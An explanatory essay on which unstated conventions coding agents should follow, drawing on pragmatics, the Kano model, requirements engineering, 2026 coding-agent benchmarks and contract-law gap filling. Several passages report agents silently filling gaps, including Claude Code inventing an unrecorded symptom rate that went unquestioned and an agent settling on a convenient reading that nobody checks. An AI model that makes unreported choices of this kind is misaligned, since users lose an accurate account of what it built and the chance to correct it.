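# Which unstated conventions a coding agent should follow without being told

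## What does a software request leave unsaid?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or Gemini CLI, is a language model that turns a plain-language request into working code. It searches the repository (the project's files and their history), edits files, runs commands and tests to check that the program works, and reports back. The request is a sentence or a few paragraphs long, and most requests omit much of what the user expects. An expectation the user did not write down is an unstated requirement, and the finished code will either meet it or fail it whether or not anyone thought about it.

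These omissions matter more as agents write more of the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with data up to September 2026. Agents wrote about 55% of the committed lines. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote practically all of them, and the share of such sessions rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. In those sessions the agent makes the hundreds of small choices that a programmer would make while writing the code by hand. The developers had all opted in to having their sessions logged, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so the figures describe early adopters better than developers in general.

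Suppose the manager of a small shop sends an agent this request:

> Add a quote calculator to our shop site: staff type an expression, it adds 10% tax and shows the total.

A colleague would probably nod and get to work. But the request leaves at least these questions open:

- If someone types an addition and a multiplication on one line, which comes first?
- Ten percent of most prices is not a whole number of cents. What happens to the remainder, and at what point in the calculation?
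- Is "1,500" fifteen hundred, or one and a half? That depends on whether the decimal mark is a point or a comma.
- Which currency is it, and where does the symbol go?
- Can staff work the calculator from the keyboard alone, or with a screen reader, the program that reads a page aloud to a blind person?
- What appears if the field is empty, or holds a word, or a division by zero?

The manager's request is typical. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of 718 messages from the SWE-chat data, each the first in its session and each asking for software work. In 88% of them, the user gave only the feature or the problem, sometimes with details such as links and dates, but not the motivation for the feature or the behaviour they wanted instead of the bug. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used benchmarks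 built from the issue reports and fixes of real software projects.

The real messages averaged 1,427 characters, against 1,672 to 2,776 for the conventional benchmarks, so a person can write at some length and still not describe what a right result would look like. A user who leaves a detail out of the first message may still have an opinion about it. The most common type of user in Baumann and colleagues' data is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. The "vague requester", who leaves the decisions to the agent, is less common.

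### Why people leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of why ordinary talk omits so much. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he observes that people in a conversation usually cooperate towards some shared purpose. From this he draws several maxims, including two about quantity, which are to give as much information as the purpose requires and to give no more. He compares this to two people mending a car, where one who needs four screws expects the other to hand over four, not two or six.

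Grice was less sure of the maxim against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time. But he noted that it can also mislead, because the hearer looks for a point in it. If a manager asked for a calculator and added "please do multiplication before addition", a colleague would wonder whether the last calculator had got this wrong. Grice stated his maxims for exchanges of information but said the scheme should extend to directing what others do, which is what a software request tries to do.

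Hearers infer much of what a speaker leaves unsaid. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver says they are low on petrol and someone answers that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. Grice called such an inferred meaning an implicature, and speakers can cancel one without contradicting themselves, here by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". Explicit instructions in a software request likewise override what an agent would otherwise infer. If the manager adds that the calculator should work strictly from left to right, like the old machine on the counter, the agent should no longer assume that multiplication comes before addition.

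Research on product quality is more useful than Grice's account for judging how much the omitted parts matter. In *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984) surveyed consumers about television sets and table clocks and argued that quality can't be measured on a single scale from bad to good. *The Kano Model* (Sauerwein, Bailom and colleagues, 1996) describes the types of requirement that follow from this. Customers don't ask for "must-be" requirements because they take them for granted; meeting one doesn't increase their satisfaction, but missing one makes them extremely dissatisfied. Customers usually do mention "one-dimensional" requirements, and their satisfaction is proportional to how well the product meets them. "Attractive" requirements are extras that customers neither request nor expect, so their presence delights customers and their absence goes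 unnoticed.

To find out which is which, researchers ask customers how they would feel if the product had a feature and how they would feel if it did not. Sauerwein and colleagues report such a survey of more than 1,500 ski customers. Good edge grip on hard snow would please 40% of them, and its absence would annoy 83%. Free servicing of the edges would please 89%, and its absence would annoy 25%. Correct arithmetic in a quote calculator is presumably a more extreme case of edge grip, because users would be annoyed if the agent got it wrong but not pleased that it got it right.

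Customers also leave attractive extras unmentioned, so an agent should not treat everything missing from a request as a must-be. The manager did not mention a button that emails the quote to the customer, and an agent that builds one has added something nobody asked for. People also differ in what they take for granted. In the ski survey, experts treated edge grip as a must-be, while novices treated it as one-dimensional. These differences matter here because the manager wrote the request but the staff will use the calculator. A manager who works with a mouse may be indifferent to screen reader support, but a blind member of staff cannot do the job without it.

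Customers sometimes leave things out for reasons other than brevity. In requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out what a system should do, tacit knowledge is whatever a customer knows and does not pass on, for any reason. *Unknown Knowns* (2011), a one-page conference paper, lists four reasons: customers may hold knowledge back for some advantage, not realise that it is worth mentioning, try to explain it and fail, or not know that they have it. None of these is quite Grice's reason, which is that the speaker expects the hearer to know already.

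In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) studied 34 simulated interviews between an analyst and customers with ideas for software. They describe a pattern in which a customer can't fully put some relevant knowledge into words and says something related instead, and the analyst can't work out the rest. For example, an art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method" for deciding who painted a picture, a phrase that stood for a whole procedure. Another customer asked for a system that shows where the bus is. The customer wanted to be able to switch to another means of transport, but this came out only because the analyst found the request puzzling and said so.

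Puzzlement of this kind was useful because it led to a question. But if the analyst settled on a plausible but wrong reading without noticing, the knowledge never came out in the interview unless some later confusion exposed the mistake. Ferrari and colleagues offer this as a vision, not a tested result, but this kind of unnoticed mistake looks like a particular hazard for coding agents, which can nearly always find some reading of a request that they can build.

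Sometimes people leave a requirement unsaid because they have not worked it out themselves. A physician in the same interviews wanted software to help general practitioners with skin complaints, and agreed that the aim was to reduce unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. When the analyst pointed out an inconsistency, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main aim was instead to help doctors recognise a condition that could be severe. The shop manager may likewise never have decided whether a discount comes off before or after tax.

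Requests to a language model are also easy to revise. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked at the standing instructions that developers write for products such as an automated trip adviser. Developers start with a minimal version, expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense, and add a line whenever they see something go wrong. This works for failures that show up early, but it often misses requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as a reminder about visas, which matters only for trips abroad. Similarly, a manager who tries the new calculator on 20 + 30 will see a correct total but won't learn how it handles multiplication.

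### Stated, implied and incidental behaviour

When a request leaves a choice open, the agent makes it. That choice is a default, and it is a silent default if the agent doesn't tell the user about it. Good defaults often come from conventions, which are ways of doing something that people in a given setting follow and expect others to follow, but a default can also come from a guess.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits solutions that had already passed their benchmark's tests, which required deciding which omissions count against an agent. It divides a finished program's behaviour into three parts, illustrated here with the quote calculator. Stated behaviour is what the request says the program must do, such as adding 10% tax. Implied behaviour is what a competent reader would infer from the request, such as doing multiplication before addition. Incidental behaviour is what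 the request leaves to the agent, such as whether the total appears below the input field or beside it.

Implied behaviour is harder, because what a reader can infer depends on what they already know. Yao and colleagues call a request underspecified when the requester has in mind some implied behaviour that a given reader can't work out from the words. The requester counts that behaviour as required, but the reader can't tell it apart from incidental behaviour. Leaving things out is harmless as long as the two share the same background, a point Yao and colleagues connect to both Grice and Kano.

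One of their cases shows how small such a gap can be. The task was to add alerts to a monitoring tool, which should report that a service has recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. The prompt did not specify whether the recovery report should give the count of successes from before or after the counter resets, and either is coherent. With the required number set to two, the reference solution, written by the task's author, gave 0, while all seven solutions that the researchers audited gave 2.

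Yao and colleagues audited the June 2026 version of DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote the prompts from scratch, and found at least one such gap in 29 of its 113 tasks. The audit covered models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it counted a gap when the prompt did not state a requirement and most of the models with passing solutions skipped it. They acknowledge that this measure is rough, since a model may recognise a requirement and still skip it. But since people who write specifications carefully leave gaps in about a quarter of them, a shop manager who writes a one-sentence request will leave many.

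### Conventions, habits, preferences and private information

Gaps in a software request look the same no matter what information would fill them, but where the agent can find that information makes a great difference.

| What is missing | Example | Where the answer lies | What the agent can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A convention | Multiplication comes before addition | Common practice outside the project | Infer it |
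| A project habit | This codebase stores money in cents | The repository | Infer it by reading the code |
| A personal preference | A blue button | The user's taste | Sometimes guess it |
| Private information | The shop's discount rule | The heads or records of the people who run the shop | Get it from them |

Conventions and habits are easy to confuse because both describe what people usually do, but a habit holds only within its project. If one shop's code stores prices as whole cents, an agent can't infer that another shop's code does too, however common the practice is among programmers.

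A gap can also move from one row to another. Making a button blue is a matter of taste, unless every other button on the site is blue, in which case it is a habit the agent can see. For the agent, a discount rule stops being private once it is in the code that calculates checkout prices. Rounding could belong in any of the four rows, and you can't tell which from the request alone.

Private information also differs from specialist knowledge. The connoisseurship method was new to the analyst who interviewed the art historian, but art historians have written about it, so a language model trained on a large share of published text may well have learned it. On such matters, an agent can be better placed than a human analyst. It has no such advantage with the discount rule, because no one has published it. A more capable model is no more likely to have learned the rule, but it can invent a more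 believable one. If the agent decides that orders over 100 get 5% off, the calculator will run and pass whatever tests the agent writes, but staff will give customers wrong quotes until someone checks one against the shop's real prices.

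## How often do coding agents miss what was not said?

Several research teams tried to measure this in 2026 and reported high failure rates. In one test, more than half of the working programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote broke a rule the request had left out. But the model had no way to work out some of these rules, which were like the shop's discount policy in that respect. Learning how often agents break conventions requires looking at what each team left out of its requests and how it chose its tasks.

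### Deleting a rule and testing for it

The most direct way to measure this is to delete part of a complete request and check whether the model supplies the missing part anyway. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) did this with 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public set of short Python exercises. For each problem, they wrote a full description, then cut some of its rules to make an ambiguous one. Every rule they cut became a hidden test, an automatic check of the finished code that the model doesn't see. They also wrote a stated test, which code can pass by following only the ambiguous description.

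They then define an intent violation rate for each problem:

> intent violation rate = (solutions that pass the stated test but fail at least one hidden test) ÷ (solutions that pass the stated test)

A program that doesn't work therefore doesn't affect the model's rate. Each model wrote five solutions per problem, so if all five passed the stated test and one broke a hidden rule, the rate for that problem is 20%. The overall rate is the average over all problems with at least one working solution.

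In August 2026 the overall violation rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1, although more than 92% of each model's solutions passed the stated test. The study used so few problems that the margins (40% to 68% for Sonnet 4.6, 50% to 77% for GPT-4.1) are too wide to tell which model is better. Most problems had at least two hidden rules, and a solution counted as a violation if it broke any of them. Of the individual rules, Sonnet 4.6 broke 34% and GPT-4.1 broke 37%.

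This was not strictly a test of coding agents, because the prompt told the models to return one function and nothing else. They had no repository to search and could not ask a question or run their code. Haing and colleagues write that the models also received the stated test, but the prompt in their appendix contains only the ambiguous description.

On most problems, either all of a model's working solutions broke a hidden rule or none did. Sonnet 4.6 produced working solutions to 47 problems. Its working solutions all broke a hidden rule on 25 of these problems, none did on 20, and some did on two. For GPT-4.1, the counts were 27, 15 and four. The 27 problems on which GPT-4.1 always broke a hidden rule include all 25 on which Sonnet 4.6 always did.

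When two models from different companies fail every time on the same problems, the outcome probably depends much more on which rule is missing than on chance or the model. So the 54.5% rate mostly reflects the mix of problems. It would have been lower if the researchers had picked more exercises of the kind that both models get right.

So it matters what the missing rules were. The paper sets out four problems in full:

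| What the request asked for | The rule it left out | Working solutions that broke the rule (both models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prime factors of a number | List them in ascending order | None |
| The unique elements of a list | Sort them in ascending order | All |
| Swap upper and lower case in a text | If the text has no letters, reverse it | All |
| A sorted copy of a list | Sort in descending order if the first and last numbers add up to an even number | All |

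Nobody who asks for a function that swaps upper and lower case expects it to turn "1234" into "4321". No convention suggests this, and a programmer who added it unasked would be doing a worse job. The rule about even sums is just as arbitrary. Both rules are private information, and a model that followed them without being told would probably have memorized the original exercise, which has been public for years.

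Ascending order is a more useful case because it appears twice. Both models always listed prime factors from smallest to largest, but Haing and colleagues point out that the standard way of finding factors produces them in that order. The models may have met the requirement without considering it. For the unique elements of a list, ascending order and the original order are both reasonable, so an unsorted answer is hard to call a mistake.

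Of the three printed problems that both models failed, two depend on an unstated rule that no reader could infer, and one depends on an unstated rule with a sensible alternative. The other 22 problems that both models always failed may be different, and one person decided what the imaginary developer had intended. Still, much of the measured failure seems to come from missing private information. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that the performance lost to vague prompts in general can hardly be recovered without information the user has.

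A separate experiment supports the all-or-nothing pattern. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave models ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 beginner-level Python tasks and asked for ten solutions to each. In results from July 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all ten solutions behaved identically and were wrong in 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, compared with about one in ten of the original tasks.

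One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Solutions often all agree on the wrong answer, so the popular method of generating several and checking whether they disagree can miss unclear requests.

### What happens when someone supplies the missing rule

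Haing and colleagues never gave the models the full descriptions, so their results can't show which rules the models broke only because they didn't know about them. An experiment in *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on more realistic work. It has 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. Each task has a bug to fix and an extra requirement of a kind that reviewers had raised on real projects. For example, an error message about an unsupported data type should include the name of that type. Separate hidden tests check the bug fix and the extra requirement.

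Each model did every task twice, once without the extra requirement and once with it written out. The share of GPT-5.5's working repairs that met the requirement rose from 54.6% when it was unstated to 70.5% when it was written out. The share that broke it therefore fell by only about a third, from about 45% to about 30%. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by 10 to 14 percentage points but also still failed often.

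These September 2026 figures come from a single run per model and condition. To make the tasks, a language model moved the reviewers' requirements into new projects and planted matching bugs. It rejected any spot where every plausible fix would automatically meet the requirement, which pushes the failure rate up.

Stating more requirements can also make models perform worse. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 71.6% of tasks without the extra requirement and 61.7% with it. Yang and colleagues saw a related effect in 2025, in tasks such as giving travel advice. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it stood alone in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when the prompt listed 19 requirements. Both results count against advising users to spell everything out.

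*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same issue for whole projects by varying how much of the specification it reveals. In each of its 480 tasks, an agent builds a program from scratch, starting from a vague request about 4% as long as the full specification. The agent can put up to 16 questions to a simulated user. Under these conditions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%.

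On a subset of 50 smaller projects, the team compared requests at three levels of vagueness with the complete specification. Only four of the six models did best with the complete specification, and scores didn't rise steadily as the request became more detailed. Even when the request included every answer the simulated user could have given, those four models scored lower than they did with the complete specification.

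The form of the information made a large difference. With GLM-5.1, putting example cases into the project folder as runnable files raised the pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the agent could already get the same examples by asking. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to quick feedback, since the agent could run its code against the examples and see what was wrong. So an agent that misses an unstated requirement may have lacked the information, or may have had it and failed to use it.

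### Failures in real repositories

Most gaps in everyday work come from short issue reports, not from a researcher deleting a rule. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 such cases from 31 Python and Java projects, including 113 bug fixes and 50 new features. The agent receives the original report and the repository from before the developers made the change. The team ran three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, and repeated every combination twice.

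In August 2026, 31.5% of runs resolved the task, meaning the change passed its tests and broke nothing that had worked before. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, reached 49.7%.

To find out what the reports had left unsaid, the researchers worked backwards from what the developers eventually did. They first interviewed ten experienced software engineers about what they need to clarify before writing code, and sorted the answers into six categories:

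- what the change should do, and how far it should reach
- business rules
- technical context
- interfaces and protocols
- code structure and naming conventions
- the detailed meaning of data structures

GPT-5.4 then compared each report with the developers' discussion, their final code and the tests, and listed the requirements the report had left unstated. Two of the researchers reviewed every list. The average task has 4.5 unstated requirements. In one task, a user of the data tool OpenRefine complained that importing tab-separated files removed spaces at the ends of values, even with trimming switched off. The unstated requirement was that the fix should not affect comma-separated files.

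Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged each failed run using the task, the reconstructed requirements, a reference plan and a shortened log of the agent's work. It assigned each failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning, writing the code, or something else such as a timeout. Depending on the combination of agent and model, requirement failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, planning failures 5.5% to 17.8%, and coding failures 7.4% to 37.4%. Requirement failures were the largest group for most combinations.

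People checked the judge on 50 failed runs and agreed with it on 46. That is good agreement overall, but 50 runs across 18 combinations average fewer than three each, which is too few to tell much about whether the differences between combinations are real. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex and Claude Code resolved almost the same share of tasks (40.5% and 39.3%), but the judge put requirement failures at 26.4% for Codex and 40.5% for Claude Code. The two agents may fail in different ways, or their logs may contain different amounts of evidence for the judge.

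Counting each failure under the earliest stage that went wrong also raises the requirements category's share, because an agent that misreads the task and then writes buggy code counts only as having misread it. The category can include agents that misunderstood something the report did say.

The bigger weakness is hindsight. The final code shows what the developers decided, and some of those decisions could reasonably have gone another way. The reviewers confirmed that the project's records supported each requirement, which is a weaker test than whether someone with only the report and the old code could have inferred it. Leaving comma-separated files alone would pass the stronger test, since most programmers avoid changing behaviour that nobody complained about, but other items on the lists may not.

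Code structure and naming, the category closest to conventions, accounts for about a tenth of the unstated requirements. Averaged over the six models, Claude Code took account of 54.2% of the requirements in this category and Codex 42.0%. An agent can often learn such habits by reading neighbouring files, so these figures are lower than one would hope. They measure how much of the list of requirements showed up in the agent's work, and Zhou and colleagues don't convert them into a rate of broken conventions.

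### Failing to look

Some of these failures happen because the agent doesn't check something it easily could. The clearest evidence comes from outside coding. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios for phone assistants, each with a simple request and an unstated requirement that the assistant can discover by inspecting a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's earphones so the two can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. To pass, the assistant has to connect the earphones and keep the podcast playing. It also has to combine the left and right channels and centre the balance, so that both people hear everything at the same volume.

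In February 2026, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%. A model passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion, so it can fail while meeting most of them. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario.

When models met some criteria and missed others, they had often acted on the first thing they saw. In one scenario, a user asked for captions during a lecture that was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Most models turned on captions in the phone's settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the sound was going, found the Apple TV and turned on captions there. Models skipped that check in 73% of scenarios of this type. More thinking time didn't reliably help. Across six models, it changed the pass rate by −3.4 to +1.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

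The software equivalent would be an agent that formats the total in the shop's quote calculator without opening the checkout page to see how prices look there. Coding agents routinely search repositories, so they may do better at this than phone assistants, but we can't tell from the scenarios.

The 48.3% also shouldn't be read as an estimate for ordinary phone requests, because the researchers made the scenarios hard on purpose. Whenever a model passed a draft scenario, the program that wrote the drafts changed it and tried again until the model failed or the attempts ran out. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model failed it and at least one passed it completely. This excluded requests that every model handles well, which raises the failure rate by an unknown amount. The assistants also couldn't ask the user questions.

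Unlike most of the coding studies, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review every scenario, partly to make sure that the hidden requirement was a shared expectation and not a quirk of the scenario's author. Some doubtful cases still got through. In one, a phone in Kenya was set to Swahili, which live captions didn't support, and the assistant had to choose British English. Models missed this kind of fallback 88% of the time, but the researchers concede that it may test knowledge of the iPhone more than an ability to infer what people want.

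### Whether a good default lasts

A model that meets an unstated requirement today may stop doing so after an update. The main evidence comes from a May 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, who tested 60 plausible requirements for code explanations, travel advice and product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten requirements and left out another ten. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 wrote the texts, and automatic checks recorded which requirements each text met.

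The models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. They did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. Handling division by zero in the quote calculator is a requirement of the second kind.

But the good results were unstable. Compliance varied more than twice as much across prompts for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After a model update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write it than the May version.

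Haing and colleagues found that models make the same choice every time when given an identical prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the prompt or the model. The two findings are compatible because a default can stay the same across repeats of one prompt and still change when someone adds an unrelated line to the instructions.

Later work partly confirms the result. The same team extended the study to health advice and lesson plans, included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and again found that unstated requirements were more likely than stated ones to get worse after an update (4.3% against 2.3%). But the models reliably met only 25.1% of the unstated requirements, fewer than in the first study. In programming, Richter and Papadakis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions differed from one another 2.8 times as much on average when the task was underspecified, though many tasks showed no variation.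 *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) links unstable text classification to prompts that leave out the instructions or the list of categories. Nobody appears to have repeated the original design with coding agents, so it is unclear how often a model update changes the conventions in the code they write.

### Why there is no single failure rate for conventions

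In these studies, models on sale in mid-2026 still often failed to supply what a requester had left out, both in short exercises and in real projects. Missing information explains only part of this, since GPT-5.5 broke many requirements it had just read. None of the studies gives a failure rate for conventions, and averaging their results wouldn't produce one.

The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. The 54.5% for Sonnet 4.6 is a share of programs that otherwise worked, while the 24.5% to 46.0% in real repositories is a share of all runs. A phone scenario counts as a failure if the assistant misses any one of several criteria.

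A more serious reason is that the choice of tasks largely determines the result. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter dropped every scenario that all the models passed, which raises the failure rate. In their audit, Yao and colleagues don't count skipping an unstated requirement as a failure if most models skip it, which lowers the rate. Using that rule to define conventions would guarantee that models follow most of them.

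The studies also mix conventions with project habits and private information. A model that fails to reverse "1234" and one that ignores a project's naming style both add to the failure rate, although only the second could have worked out what was wanted. The most familiar conventions hardly appear. None of the studies reports how often an agent gets operator precedence, rounding or date formats wrong. Models may handle the easiest of these so reliably that a benchmark designed to be difficult would leave them out.

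Most of these results also predate the strongest models now on sale. *SWE-Clar* (2026) does test GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on incomplete requirements, but it lets the agent question a simulated client, so it measures a different skill.

A proper measurement would start from ordinary requests. Before any model had seen a request, people who know the field would list the conventions that apply to it, leaving out whatever only the requester could know. Current agents would then do each task twice, once with the conventions written out and once without. Comparing the failures in the two runs would show how many came from leaving the conventions unstated.

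## What makes a convention safe to follow without being told?

A convention is safe to follow without being told if the user, and anyone else the software affects, would be unlikely to object on learning what the agent had done. Some established conventions fail this test. For years, websites ticked the "I agree" box in advance and most visitors came to expect it, but an agent should not do this silently.

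Five properties help show whether a convention is safe to follow without being told: whether the people concerned agree on it, whether it has support in the project, whether a standard or law backs it, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how it affects people outside the conversation. No single property guarantees that a convention is safe.

### The five tests

The most obvious test is whether the people affected by a convention agree on it. If the shop's calculator prints an itemised quote, the lines should be numbered from 1, because the people reading it will expect that, even though programmers often count from 0. The order of saved quotes fails this test, because some staff will expect the newest first, as in an inbox, and others the oldest first, as in a ledger. The agent can reasonably pick either order.

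A project's existing practice is often better evidence for a convention than general agreement, because it comes from people who have to work with the result. If every page of a shop's site shows prices with two decimals, a calculator on that site should too. A layout that appears on only one page, which nobody has edited for years, isn't safe to follow because the agent can't tell whether anyone chose it deliberately.

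A standard or law can back a convention even when the user has never heard of it. Suppose the manager wants to export price quotes to a spreadsheet, and the agent writes a CSV file, which separates values with commas. A product name that contains a comma would spill into a second column unless the agent puts quotation marks around it. RFC 4180, the best-known description of the format, includes this rule, and spreadsheet programs rely on it. RFC 4180 also makes the comma the separator, which fails in a German office, where Excel normally expects semicolons. A standard only helps if the software that opens the file follows it.

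A silent default is also safer when a wrong choice does little harm. If the total appears below the input field and the manager wants it beside it, the agent can move it in a minute. But a choice that is easy to change can still do harm if nobody notices it. *The model won't question your premise* (Leth, 2026) describes testing an app that tries to work out which food is making someone ill. The tests used invented food diaries, in which Claude Code had made the culprit food cause symptoms about half the times the imaginary person ate it.

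Leth had not chosen that number, and the model had not recorded it. It went unquestioned in later sessions, through six rounds of tuning. It made the problem much too easy, since people who fall ill every other time can usually find the cause without an app. When Leth tried a milder effect, the earlier results no longer held. This is one developer's anecdote, but it shows why an agent should weigh how much later work will depend on a default before choosing it.

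Finally, a default is safe only if it doesn't harm people who never see the request. Suppose the calculator also records the customer's name. The name field should accept any letter, because if it accepted only A to Z, a customer called Zoë or Nguyễn couldn't give their name correctly. The manager may never find out, since that customer might shop elsewhere.

### When the tests disagree

Pre-ticked consent boxes for cookies are unlawful in the European Union, even though they have been widely used and the existing project often supports using them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a box the visitor has to untick does not give valid consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British sites and found that only about 12% met the minimum legal requirements it tested for. A model that learned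 web design from sites like these was probably trained on more unlawful consent pop-ups than lawful ones.

Project habits can conflict with safety in a similar way. Some old code builds database commands by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, which lets an attacker type a command instead of a name. An agent that adds a search box to such a site should write the new code safely instead of copying the habit, and it should tell the user about the old code, because the customers whose data is at risk have no say in how the site's code is written.

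When a project's conventions merely differ from outside practice, the agent should usually follow the project's. PEP 8, Python's official style guide, recommends naming conventions but ranks consistency within a project above consistency with the guide.

Illegality or serious harm to outsiders can rule out a convention, however common it is. Agreement, project support and standards help the agent find the right default, and the project's own evidence usually counts most. The more harm a wrong guess would do, the more of this evidence the agent needs before it follows a convention without mentioning it. These tests won't settle every case. For example, the agent may not know which country's law applies, and then it should mention the issue rather than silently decide the legal question itself.

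### What contract law does about gaps

Lawyers have long worked on a similar problem. No contract covers everything that might happen, so courts need rules for whatever the parties left out. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) gives an economic theory of these rules. It distinguishes immutable rules, which the parties can't change, from default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. In American sales law, the duty to act in good faith is immutable. The warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose is a default, which the buyer and seller can agree to drop.

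Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a "penalty default", a term the parties would not want. Sometimes one party stays silent because it gains by withholding information from the other, and a penalty default pushes that party to speak up. A common view was that courts should instead use the term most parties would have wanted, which saves most people the trouble of writing it down. Ayres and Gertner replied that this assumes the parties left the gap to save effort.

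Their classic example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier delivered the shaft late. The court did not make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Millers who face unusually large losses therefore have a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

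American sales law uses both approaches. A court can supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. It refuses even though the parties meant to trade, because they can settle the quantity beforehand much more easily than a court can work it out later.

A coding agent faces both kinds of gap. The order of operations is like the missing price, because a reasonable answer exists outside the conversation. If the manager asks for a calculator that applies "our usual discount" and the repository doesn't contain the rule, the gap is more like the missing quantity. An agent that can't reach the manager could build the discount setting, leave it empty, and have the calculator show no total until someone fills it in. This would be a mild penalty default, a nuisance that gets the manager to supply the rule, which an invented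 5% discount would not do.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this literature to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They argued that reward functions, the scores developers use to train a system, are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. In their example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense supply terms that nobody wrote down. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to read those outside norms, since better-written rewards can't cover everything.

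The argument applies well to software requests, but they differ from contracts in several ways. An agent can usually ask before it has built anything, whereas a court fills the gap after the parties are already in dispute. A short question draws out the missing information, as a penalty default would, with much less annoyance, so penalty defaults make sense mainly when nobody is available to answer. The agent must judge separately whether the question is worth the interruption.

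Penalty defaults also depend on someone knowing the rule and keeping quiet on purpose. The manager doesn't know which defaults the agent will apply and rarely gains by hiding what the shop needs. The requirements interviews showed that people may not realise they have something to say, so an agent that punished silence would often punish people for omissions they weren't aware of.

The analogy also leaves out an important safeguard. A court that fills a gap is independent of both parties, but a coding agent fills the gap and then does the work itself. If it settles on a convenient reading, that choice will stand unless the user or a test happens to catch it.

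### What developers tell their models

AI companies now publish guidance on how their models should handle what users leave out of their requests. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The constitution says Claude should attend to "background desiderata", the implicit standards an answer should meet even though the user never stated them. For example, someone who wants help with code probably doesn't want it in a different programming language.

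They add that users might not mention these standards even when describing their goals. If so, an agent can't rely on a general question such as "is there anything else I should know?" to learn them. It has to know the conventions well enough to apply them, or at least to ask about a specific one.

The constitution also covers how literally to read a request. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Askell and colleagues generally prefer this kind of judgment to fixed rules, which can't anticipate every situation, but they see a stronger case for rules where mistakes are severe. This fits the ordering of the tests above, in which law and serious harm are fairly firm limits and the rest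 depends on weighing evidence.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. In the revision, OpenAI adds a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and asks for care towards the people a model's work affects.

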